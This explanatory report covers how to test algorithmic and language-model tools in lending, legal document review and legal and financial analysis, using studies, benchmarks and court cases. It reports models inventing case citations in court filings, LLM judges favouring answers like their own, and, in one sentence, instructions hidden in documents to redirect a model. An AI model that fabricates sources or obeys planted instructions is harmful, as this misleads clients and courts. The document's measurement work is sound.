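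Another approach is to adjust the models so that they disagree less. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes corrections that do this with some loss of accuracy. The corrections may make decisions easier to defend, but they add no information about the applicant, so they would not help in the thin-file example, where the models already agreed.

### How lenders produce reasons for a refusal

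A lender that uses a simple points-based score can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose a score adds one point for each €1,000 of income, subtracts two for each €1,000 of debt, and adds three for each year of credit history. The lender approves applicants with at least 34 points. An applicant with an income of €30,000, debts of €10,000 and four years of history has 22 points. The table shows three ways to explain her refusal.

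| Method | Income | Debts | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points below the average applicant (€42,000, €7,000, 6 years) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Points below a typical applicant who just passed (€32,000, €8,000, 6 years) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Change that would be enough by itself | €12,000 more | €6,000 less | 4 years more |

The main reason is low income in the first row and short credit history in the second. In the third, the most useful advice is probably to pay off €6,000 of debt. All three explanations describe the same model correctly, but they differ because the lender compared the applicant with different people or looked for a remedy instead of a cause.

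Complex models need a further rule because their inputs interact. Suppose a model gives an ordinary applicant a 5% risk of default. High debts alone raise this to 8%, a short history alone raises it to 7%, and both together raise it to 20%. Of the 15 extra points, debts account for 3 if the lender adds them first and 13 if it adds them second. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over every possible order. Here that gives 8 points to debts and 7 to history. For n inputs, the value for input i is

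φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is any set of the other inputs and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S.

The values assigned to an applicant's inputs always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the starting point. Calculating them requires leaving some inputs out, but most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill the gaps. It may use values from random applicants, which can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Or it may use only values that fit the applicant's other facts, but then an input can be counted as a reason because it is correlated with another input. The two methods can rank the same applicant's reasons differently.

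A counterfactual explanation has the form "you would have been approved if your debts had been €6,000 lower". Software searches for the smallest change in the inputs that would move the prediction across the approval threshold. To compare changes in debt with changes in length of credit history, whoever builds the software has to choose how much weight to give each. Some changes are no use to the applicant, who can add four years to her credit history only by waiting. The explanation also applies only to the current model, so if the lender retrains it before she reapplies, paying off €6,000 may no longer be enough.

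Multiplicity affects reasons as well as decisions. Marx and colleagues show two models that predict rearrest with identical error rates, but one gives being 25 or younger a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 10.3. A person given an accurate explanation of both models still could not tell how much age mattered. An input can also seem indispensable only because the developer did not look for a substitute. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) studies a Fair Isaac credit dataset in which one input is a risk score bought from an outside agency. Its analysis suggests that more understandable inputs could easily replace that score, though an analyst might conclude that every model needs it. The replacements would give applicants better reasons, because an applicant who hears that her external risk score was too low learns almost nothing.

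Before sending an applicant the reasons for a decision, a lender can recalculate them with each of its few hundred retrained models. If short credit history is among the top reasons in nearly all of the models, the applicant can rely on it more than on a reason that appears in half. The notice must still give the reasons from the model that made the decision, even when the retrained models produce different ones.

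### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this requirement still applies when lenders use complex algorithms. Its press release of May 2022 said the explanations must be specific and accurate. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed whether lenders could rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms when those reasons did not accurately describe the decision.

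Neither circular is still in force; the bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Withdrawing guidance does not change the Act, so a lender that uses a complicated model must still give specific reasons, but it no longer has the regulator's official explanation of how to do so. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), advised companies to record how their policies comply with the law itself, and noted that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits would continue.

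Two months later, Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending practices, including its use of AI models, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The National Law Review reported that the settlement resolved allegations under the state's consumer protection law and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The state alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate refusal notices, which kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. It also alleged that the company had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and had not tested them for disparate impact, meaning worse results for some groups even without intent to discriminate.

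One input Earnest used was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The state said this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms. Such an average may help predict defaults across many borrowers, but a lender that uses it judges a careful borrower partly by the defaults of others from the same college. Earnest agreed to stop using the average, end a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and report regularly to the state on its compliance.

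## Measuring what a document review missed

Document reviews are easier to test than credit models because a law firm can open any document that its review rejected, whereas a lender cannot find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Rereading a million documents is impractical, though, so the firm has to estimate from a sample how many responsive ones it missed. The estimate can be badly wrong if the sample comes from the wrong set of documents or if the person judging it makes mistakes.

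### From keyword searches to written instructions

American court rules require each party to make a reasonable search for the documents its opponent has requested, in proportion to what is at stake, and a lawyer has to sign the response. The search does not have to find everything. Lawyers used to read through paper files. As records moved onto computers, lawyers began to search for keywords and read only the documents that contained them.

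David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword searching in 1985, in a study that Ahmadia and colleagues call a landmark. The searchers, experienced legal practitioners who knew the documents well, believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive ones, but the true figure was about 20%. A keyword search misses any document that describes the same events in other words, and people who read only the search results can't tell that those documents are missing.

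People who read every document still miss relevant ones. Ahmadia and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack that compared exhaustive reading with technology-assisted review and found that human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents.

The trained classifiers that came onto the market in the 2010s learn from lawyers' decisions. In the older method, TAR 1, lawyers label a training set and the software builds a classifier from it. They also label a control set, a random sample that the software never trains on, and compare the classifier's predictions for those documents with their own decisions. They add training documents until the two agree closely enough. The classifier then scores the whole collection, and lawyers read every document that scores above a cut-off.

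TAR 2, or continuous learning, has no separate training stage. The software retrains on reviewers' decisions as they read, and usually moves the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. The team stops when responsive documents become rare. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, simulated three ways of choosing training documents on eight review tasks. Reviewers had to read less to reach the same recall when the software helped choose the training documents. However, a topic the software ranks low at the start may stay at the bottom of the queue, where nobody reads it, so teams need to sample the low-ranked documents from time to time.

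A language model can start without labelled examples by following the review protocol that senior lawyers already write, sometimes dozens of pages long, to tell human reviewers what counts as responsive. *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this approach with GPT-4 in a live legal matter, which it calls the first study of its kind. It reports recall of 96% for the model and about 55% for human reviewers. Relativity, which published the study, sells a review tool that works this way.

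### Deciding what counts as finished

Ahmadia and colleagues describe a procedure for checking any of these methods. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells both classifiers and a language-model tool. Their view that courts should look at measured results rather than the choice of technology suits the company. But the procedure uses ordinary statistics, and an opponent can use it just as well.

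Measuring what a review missed begins before the review, when the legal team writes down its target recall and precision, the margin of error it will accept, who will judge the final sample, and what result would require further review. This plan can fit on a single page. Many lawyers regard a review as complete at 75% or 80% recall, but Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed figure. A patent case that depends on technical documents may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. A team can also reach high recall at the expense of precision. At 95% recall and 10% precision, it selects nine irrelevant documents for every responsive one.

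They also advise the producing side not to promise its opponent a target in advance, or at least to keep a way of changing it, because a collection can turn out to be harder to review than expected. An opponent might reply that a target means little if it can change after the results arrive. The parties can still agree on how to measure the results, even if they cannot agree on a target.

The team then estimates richness, the share of documents that are responsive, by labelling a random sample of the collection. If the team uses a language model, it writes instructions for the model, tries them on a small, varied set of documents, and corrects them. It tests the finished instructions on a new random sample, typically about 1,000 documents, before running them on the whole collection. Whoever writes the instructions should not see the documents in this test. As with a fraud model, a team that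 makes changes after seeing the results needs a new sample. A change in the underlying model or in the collection may also require a new test.

After the review, the team draws a final random sample. Qualified lawyers judge each document without knowing what the review decided. They then recheck every document where they and the review disagree, this time knowing both answers, and record each change of mind. The team calculates recall, precision and elusion (the share of set-aside documents that are responsive), and gives an interval for each. If the results fall short, the team can lower the cut-off, rewrite the instructions or have other people reread the doubtful documents. It then samples again to see whether the changes worked.

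### One sample or several

Large cases often combine review methods. Ahmadia and colleagues describe an imaginary case with 1,000,000 documents, in which people read 200,000, a continuously learning classifier ranks 300,000 and a language model labels 500,000. They recommend a single random sample from the whole collection, because the opposing party receives one set of documents and wants to know how complete it is. In their example, 400 of the 1,600 sampled documents are responsive. The review had found 350 of these, so its estimated recall is 87.5%, give or take 3.3 percentage points.

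These figures do not support the conclusion that the review performed well across all three methods. If responsive documents are equally common in all three parts, about 80 of the 400 responsive documents come from the part that people read. If 30 of the 50 missed documents were among those 80, recall would be 62.5% for the human readers and almost 94% for the software, but the combined figure would still be 87.5%. The team can calculate recall for each method because it knows which one handled each document, but an estimate based on 80 documents has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

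A stratified sample gives a better estimate for each part of the collection. The team divides the collection, for example by review method, date or document type, and draws a separate random sample from each part. It then has to weight the results. Suppose a review selects 100,000 documents and sets aside 900,000. The team samples 500 of the selected documents and finds 400 responsive, then samples 1,500 of the others and finds 15. Each sampled document stands for 200 documents in the selected pile and 600 in the other, so the team estimates that the review found 80,000 responsive documents and missed 9,000, a recall of 90%. Adding the samples together without weighting them would give 400 of 415, or 96%.

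### Low elusion with poor recall

It is tempting to read an elusion of 1% as a recall of 99%. Elusion is a share of the documents set aside, however, while recall is a share of all the responsive documents. The two are related by

recall = (precision × selected) ÷ (precision × selected + elusion × set aside),

where "selected" and "set aside" are numbers of documents. If a review of 1,000,000 documents sets aside 900,000 with an elusion of 1%, it has missed 9,000 responsive documents. The table shows what that means for recall at different levels of richness.

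| Richness | Responsive documents | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 9,000 | 82% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 9,000 | 55% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The review in the last row was no better than picking documents at random, since it selected a tenth of the collection and found a tenth of the responsive documents. A firm that set aside every document unread would also have an elusion of 1%, so an elusion figure means little unless the firm also gives the richness of the collection. Even a sample of 300 set-aside documents with no responsive ones among them is weak evidence here, because it is consistent with an elusion of up to about 1%.

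When responsive documents are rare, the recall estimate is also very uncertain. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, of which about 2%, or 10,000, are responsive. The review selects 8,500 documents. A sample of 1,500 from the remaining 491,500 contains 10 responsive documents, an elusion of 0.67%. At that rate, the review missed almost 3,300 responsive documents, and its estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%.

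That interval does not account for the margin of error in the figure of 10,000, which comes from an earlier sample. The team would do better to sample the 8,500 selected documents as well and use the formula above. If about 6,700 of them were responsive, recall would be between roughly 53% and 80% for the same range of elusion.

A sample of 385 cases is enough to measure any share to within 5 percentage points, but to measure recall, all 385 must be responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that people in the field often mistake 385 for the size of the whole sample. If 2% of the documents are responsive, a random sample would need about 19,000 documents to include 385 responsive ones.

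### The Redgrave comparison

The Redgrave study, introduced earlier, measured recall as Ahmadia and colleagues recommend, using a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection of 45,004. An expert who did not see the results of either review marked 73 of the sampled documents as responsive. The documents came from the public archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt, and the legal test was hard. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough to make a document responsive; it had to show compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances.

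Robert Keeling, a co-managing partner of the law firm Redgrave, gives the main results in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's website. The counts and 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Language model | Classifier with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found in the sample | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall | 88% (78% to 93%) | 64% (53% to 74%) |
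| Precision | 29% (23% to 35%) | 39% (31% to 48%) |
| Elusion | 1% (0.6% to 2.2%) | 3% (2.0% to 4.3%) |
| Human time | about 18 hours | about 1,123 hours |

A difference in recall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even if the two reviews had missed entirely different documents. Across the whole collection, the language model missed an estimated 400 responsive documents and the reviewers an estimated 1,170.

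The language model also selected nearly twice as many documents as the reviewers, about 10,100 against 5,400, and some 7,200 of its selections were not responsive. The 18 hours do not include reading those selections. If senior lawyers checked every selected document at an assumed rate of 50 an hour, they would add about 200 hours to the language model's total and 110 to the reviewers'. The language model would then save a little over 80% of the total hours, which is still a large saving but well below the 98% given in Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, the page where the company distributes the study.

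Relativity describes the study as independent. It makes both tools, so which one performed better mattered less to it than whether customers would buy the newer one. Cimplifi, a company that sells document-review services, hosted the data and carried out the conventional review under Redgrave's supervision. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), its reviewers did not know they were taking part in a study. The lawyer who ran the language-model review presumably knew, and may have taken more care than usual.

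The comparison covered only the first round of review. Cimplifi says its paid work also includes quality control and expert oversight, which might have caught some of the reviewers' errors. Keeling cautions against treating the results as a benchmark for every case, because they depend on the documents, the instructions and the people in charge.

An article about the study by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues has a less cautious headline, *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*. Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, objects in *Gen AI TAR* that the study compared a language model with one team using one classifier. In his view, it shows that a language model can be a better engine for technology-assisted review, but offers no evidence about the summaries and chronologies that lawyers also ask such tools to write. He otherwise regards it as serious work. He notes that the study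 counted close calls against the language model and attributes the 64% to this team and set-up, not to continuous learning in general.

### Why the reviewers' own check reported 100%

The conventional review team ran the usual test of completeness by sampling the documents it had set aside. The result suggested that the team had found 100% of the responsive material, but the expert estimated 64% from a random sample.

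According to Cameron, when a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, that document drops out of the set going to the opponent. The standard check doesn't catch the error because it samples only documents that the classifier ranked too low for anyone to read. The mistake also becomes a training example for the classifier, which can push similar documents down the ranking.

The recall of such a review is the share of responsive documents that reach a reviewer, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers accept. In the Redgrave study, the reviewers rejected about 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, which accounts for nearly all of the 26 they missed. The classifier had sent the reviewers almost all of the responsive documents, and the standard check measured only that step.

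The two recall figures are not directly comparable, because only the 64% accounts for responsive documents that human reviewers rejected. If the same reviewers had checked the language model's selections and rejected responsive documents at the same rate, its recall would have fallen to about 58%. A firm that plans to have people check the tool's selections before sending them to the opponent can expect lower recall than the tool achieves alone, unless its reviewers are more accurate than these were.

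Sampling the whole collection, as Ahmadia and colleagues recommend, avoids the false 100% because the sample includes documents that reviewers read and rejected. Someone outside the review team should judge the sample, since reviewers who have misunderstood the test for responsiveness will repeat the mistake there. Cameron adds that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check a production by relying on the tool's own performance figure.

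### When the expert changed his mind

After his blind reading, the expert reread 151 documents that he had marked not responsive but the language model had marked responsive. This time he could see the model's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed 10 of them to responsive and, according to Cameron, another 6 to borderline. Keeling takes this as a sign that the tool can help an expert find what he overlooked, and points out that the expert kept his original decision in most cases.

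Cameron draws a less comfortable conclusion. If the 10 new answers are right, the expert had at first found at most 73 of 83 responsive documents, or about 88%. His judgement was the study's standard for perfect recall, yet he had found no larger a share of the documents than the tool he was grading. If the new answers are wrong, he had abandoned correct decisions after reading a fluent explanation, which is a known danger when people check a machine's work. No second expert reviewed the changes, so it is unclear from the study which happened.

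The second look also covered only one kind of disagreement. The expert was not shown the model's reasons for rejecting the 9 documents he had marked responsive, and seeing them might have led him to change some of those decisions too. The two-pass check that Ahmadia and colleagues describe would have included these documents, because it covers every conflict. But rechecking disagreements cannot find documents that the expert and the model both wrongly rejected.

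Adding the 10 changed documents raises the model's recall slightly, to 74 of 83, or 89%. But the model and the expert both marked 767 documents in the sample not responsive. If 1% of those were in fact responsive, the model would have missed about 8 more documents, and its recall would be 74 of 91, or 81%. The interval of 78% to 93% allows for chance in drawing the sample but not for the expert's mistakes. Having another expert judge part of the sample blind would show how much error those mistakes add.

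Disagreement between competent lawyers also limits the recall that anyone can achieve. Suppose two experts each mark 100 documents in a sample as responsive, but agree on only 70 of them. A tool that copied the first expert perfectly would have a recall of 70% when the second graded it. This may explain some of the gap in the Redgrave study. If the lawyer who wrote the model's instructions interpreted the legal test as the expert did, and the reviewers interpreted it differently, the model would score higher even if both reviews applied their own interpretations without error. A firm can reduce such differences by having the expert and the reviewers label the same few dozen documents before the review starts and discuss their disagreements.

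### An earlier test on 1,600 documents

Keeling and three co-authors also tested Relativity's language-model tool on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. Measured against human reviewers' decisions, the tool had a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%. (A preprint gave 89% and 85%.) The results varied with the type of document. They were more mixed when the tool sorted documents by legal issue, where accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue.

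The recall is close to the 88% in the Redgrave study, but the precision is almost three times as high. The difference could come from a better tool, an easier legal test or greater richness, meaning a higher share of responsive documents in the collection. In the Redgrave sample, the tool wrongly selected about 17% of the documents that were not responsive. A tool with that false positive rate and a recall of 83.9% would reach a precision of about 85% in a collection where just over half of the documents were responsive, but only about 9% in one where 2% were.

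The test of 1,600 documents also used a different benchmark, agreement with the human reviewers. If the tool found a responsive document that the reviewers had overlooked, it would count as a false positive. The figures therefore measure how well the tool reproduces an ordinary review, including its mistakes.

### What courts require

The federal rules set no minimum recall, and judges have rarely said how complete a review has to be. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion to approve technology-assisted review. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, he relied on the quality checks the producing party had built into its process. He also thought a court probably couldn't decide when a review might stop until the parties had trained the software and verified its results. By 2015, another decision from the same court treated a producing party's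 right to use such software as settled law.

The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* that no authority had yet issued an equivalent ruling declaring it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided by a federal magistrate judge in California on 1 July 2026, came close to such a ruling. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes the dispute, in which subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accused the company of monopolizing a market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over its employees' files and then let Relativity's language-model tool make the final decision on each document that matched. People would check samples of each category of result.

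The subscribers asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions. Judge Laurel Beeler refused, treating the request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searches, which courts allow only with evidence of a specific deficiency. The subscribers had pointed only to the size of the task, 204,444 documents. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose that it intended to use technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so.

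Toal and colleagues, of the law firm Paul, Weiss, think the decision should reassure companies that have hesitated to use such tools. They attribute LinkedIn's success to the process it built around the tool, including sampling and validation. But the judge did not order LinkedIn to disclose its sampling results, so the decision is not evidence that the review was complete. The decision also leaves the requesting side in an awkward position, because it cannot obtain the figures that would be the most direct evidence of a deficiency.

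A requesting party may also discover a missed document by obtaining a relevant email from someone else and noticing that it is missing from the production. In a 2023 case in Illinois, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, running an additional search term over the set-aside documents cast doubt on the results of an elusion test. It is easier to agree on what will be disclosed before the review begins. In litigation against Uber in 2024, in the same federal district as the LinkedIn case, the parties had agreed that the company would disclose recall and richness. The court resolved their dispute about the details without setting a percentage for either measure.

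Judge Beeler also declined to stop LinkedIn from using the search strings first. The subscribers had never argued that the strings were too narrow, and running the tool over everything would have meant processing several terabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days. Those talks may have a larger effect than the tool's error rate on how much the subscribers receive. If the strings match 60% of the responsive documents and the tool finds 88% of those, the whole process finds 53%. Sampling only the documents that matched would still give a figure of 88%, so the subscribers would also need a sample of the documents the strings left out.

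## Testing language models on legal and financial analysis

A document-review tool gives a label, but a tool that answers questions about contracts or company accounts may write a thousand words. The client may rely on a single false statement in that answer, or be harmed because it leaves out an exception.

### Marking an answer in free text

Evaluators usually mark a long answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. *Legal Research Bench*, a test from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, contains 413 research questions about US law written by practising lawyers. Each question has a reference answer and a rubric that lists the items a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. The partial-credit score is the weighted share of items that an answer satisfies, while the all-pass score counts an answer only if it satisfies every item.

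In the results of 17 August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 90.6% with partial credit and 55.3% on the all-pass measure. If a model independently had a 90.6% chance of satisfying each of nine rubric items, it would satisfy all nine 41% of the time. The actual all-pass score is higher, partly because some rubrics are short and probably also because misses cluster in the harder questions. Vals AI prefers the all-pass score because a partly correct answer may seem sound but omit a critical point. Partial credit is more informative for a lawyer who will check and complete the draft.

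A rubric of required points can miss false statements that its authors did not anticipate, and longer answers have more room for them. The reference answers average 536 words, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,300.

Marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so Vals AI uses another language model, GPT-5.4, as the judge. The judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the average individual expert. Even so, small marking errors add up under all-pass scoring, where an answer must pass every item. A judge that wrongly failed 2% of correct items would fail about 17% of perfect nine-item answers.

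A model used as a judge may also favour answers like its own. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 newer models and found that this self-preference was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. An organization that uses a model as a judge should have its own experts mark a sample of the same answers.

### Five kinds of error

The errors in a written answer differ in how much harm they do and how easily someone can find them.

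| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A brief cites a court decision that does not exist | Look up the citation |
| Unsupported claim | The decision exists but does not say what the brief claims | Read the decision |
| Omission | A summary leaves out the supplier's right to cancel | Read the whole contract |
| Wrong figure | A report gives last year's debt as this year's | Compare with the original table |
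| Wrong calculation | The inputs are right but the growth rate is wrong | Redo the arithmetic |

Invented sources are the easiest errors to catch because software can compare citations with a database. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project. The problems she describes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly damage the client's position, which no database search will find. Omissions take the most work to check for because someone has to read the document, which the tool was meant to make unnecessary.

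Automatic citation checks make mistakes too. Researchers at Columbia University ran one on 21.6 million references in scientific papers, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). It flagged 1,135 as fabricated. Experts examined 400 of those and confirmed 85.8%, which is high precision for such a rare fault but still means that about one flag in seven was wrong.

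The rate of invented sources has fallen sharply in some tests. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented any. But a preprint from the Columbia group in September 2026 found that 26 models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked for. Both results could be right, because the 26 models may include many weaker ones, and asking for references on a narrow medical point is a different task from asking for a short review. A hallucination rate therefore applies to a particular model and task.

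### What retrieval can and cannot fix

Most professional tools use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. A common method divides the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and tells the model to answer from and cite those passages. This reduces invented sources because the model can copy a real citation instead of generating a plausible one.

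The search can still miss a relevant passage. Suppose a contract caps the supplier's liability at €1 million and a later amendment raises the cap to €5 million. If the search returns only the original clause, the model may give the wrong cap and cite a real clause to support it. The risk grows with the number of passages needed to answer a question. If the search has a 95% chance of finding each passage, independently of the others, it has about an 81% chance of finding all the passages for an answer that requires four.

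Even with the right passages, the model can misread them or add something from its training. The passages may also be unreliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that legal databases now mark invented cases that appear in real court records. A search that ignored those marks could retrieve the name of a fake case from a genuine decision. Someone can also hide instructions to the model in a document.

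It helps to record separately whether the search found the right passages and whether the model used them correctly, because a better model will not fix a search that misses amendments.

### Tests of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools when some sellers were claiming that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The researchers registered their method before running the test, which made it harder to adjust the measure to suit the results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Those rates describe 2024 products and are too old to guide a purchase today, but they showed that a seller's promise of no hallucinations could be badly wrong.

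There is little newer independent evidence on commercial products. In October 2025, Vals AI compared three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Both the legal tools and ChatGPT outperformed lawyers (LawNext, *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025), and Counsel Stack did best across all the criteria. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. vLex, a third large provider, agreed to but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit tools designed for large organizations. Because vendors can stay out or withdraw, the published scores probably make the market look better than it is.

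*Legal Research Bench* avoids this problem by testing the underlying models and giving them all the same tools for searching case law and the web. It therefore does not measure any legal product a firm might buy. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model (August 2026) | Answers that passed every check | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
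| Claude Opus 5 | 115 of 208 (55.3%) | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 103 of 208 (49.5%) | $9.79 | 22 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 of 208 (48.1%) | $21.61 | 77 minutes |

Vals AI calls Opus 5 the single best model by a clear margin. It leads the second-best model by 12 questions, and the chance that a lead of this size is luck depends on how many questions only one of the two models answered correctly. If there were 50 such questions and Opus 5 got 31 of them right, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 12% of the time.

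Differences between question types are more useful to a buyer. Every model scored 6 to 17 percentage points lower on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that disagree or states with different rules. Opus 5 passed 77% of health-law questions but only 41% of family-law questions. The test had 22 family-law questions, so the true pass rate for family law could be from about 23% to 61%.

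One of the sample questions shows what checking an answer involves. A Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers, the compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The haulage company asks whether it can stop paying the finance company that owns the trailers. One model's answer is no, with citations to several sections of the Virginia code, but the supporting court decision is from Iowa. The decision is on the right subject, and many states use the same model law. A lawyer would still want to check whether Virginia's courts have followed the decision before advising the haulage company to keep paying.

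### Tests on contracts

Good recent evidence on contract review is even harder to find. The closest test is Vals AI's *CorpFin*, in which models answer questions about long credit agreements. On 12 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first with 73.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 71.8% and Kimi K3 with 71.6%.

Vals AI has since retired the test because new models were scoring about the same. The best model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so the test had probably not become too easy, which is the usual reason for such a plateau. The remaining questions may be very hard, or some of their reference answers may be wrong or open to dispute. In either case, a firm should not assume that models have mastered credit agreements.

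A question-and-answer test is also easier than real review. The question "What is the maximum debt ratio?" identifies the term to look for. A lawyer reviewing a contract has to notice unusual terms and missing standard ones without being asked about them. Someone considering a tool for this work can remove a clause from a few old contracts and check whether the tool reports it missing.

### Fabricated citations in court

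The best-known failures are court filings that cite invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief containing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Because a model can invent the text of a case as well as its citation, checking a citation requires a separate source.

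Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of such cases. He mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

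The problem seemed to be growing in the first half of the year. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counted 574 American cases in those six months, compared with 526 in all of 2025. But the worldwide quarterly totals that Robert reports then fell, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases by 23 November, a pace that would bring it to only about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Some of the latest drop may be due to delay, since Charlotin has probably not yet found all the recent decisions.

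These counts can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 376 cases from the third quarter would be 0.04% of a million AI-assisted filings, or 3.8% of 10,000. The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before filing. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

The counts also don't show who makes the most mistakes. A collection by Lee, a British barrister, reached 100 entries in October 2026, and 64 of them involved people or companies without a lawyer. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, says that such shares do not establish which groups make errors at a higher rate. People without lawyers may use AI more often, or their opponents may check their citations more carefully. Lee's collection also includes suspected and disputed incidents,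 so it is not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors that classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. These figures probably overstate the share of invented cases, because a clerk can discover one in a minute but may miss a subtle misstatement. The mix may also be changing. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that a US federal appeals court said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If models invent fewer cases, a firm that only checks whether each case exists will catch a smaller share of the errors.

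### Questions about company accounts

In financial analysis, a tool has to find the right numbers and use them correctly. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests both skills with questions about American companies' public filings. The model can search the filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. Each question's rubric includes "dealbreakers", essential facts or numbers without which an answer scores zero. The best scores in June 2026 varied widely by type of task.

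| Type of task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Summaries, simple calculations, comparing results with forecasts | above 70% |
| Changes in disclosures, share-price reactions | mid-60s |
| Adjusting reported profits, comparing companies' valuations | 45% to 50% |
| Building financial models, analysing past acquisitions | 23% at most |

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall score at 57.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 53.9%. No model answered more than 46% of the questions perfectly. By 30 August, the top partial-credit score had risen to 60.6%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026).

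The score depends on the test as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% in May on an earlier version of the same test, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. The newer version has harder questions and is stricter about rounding. Scores on FinanceBench, an older set of questions about company filings, are even less useful for judging how a tool would handle today's harder tasks.

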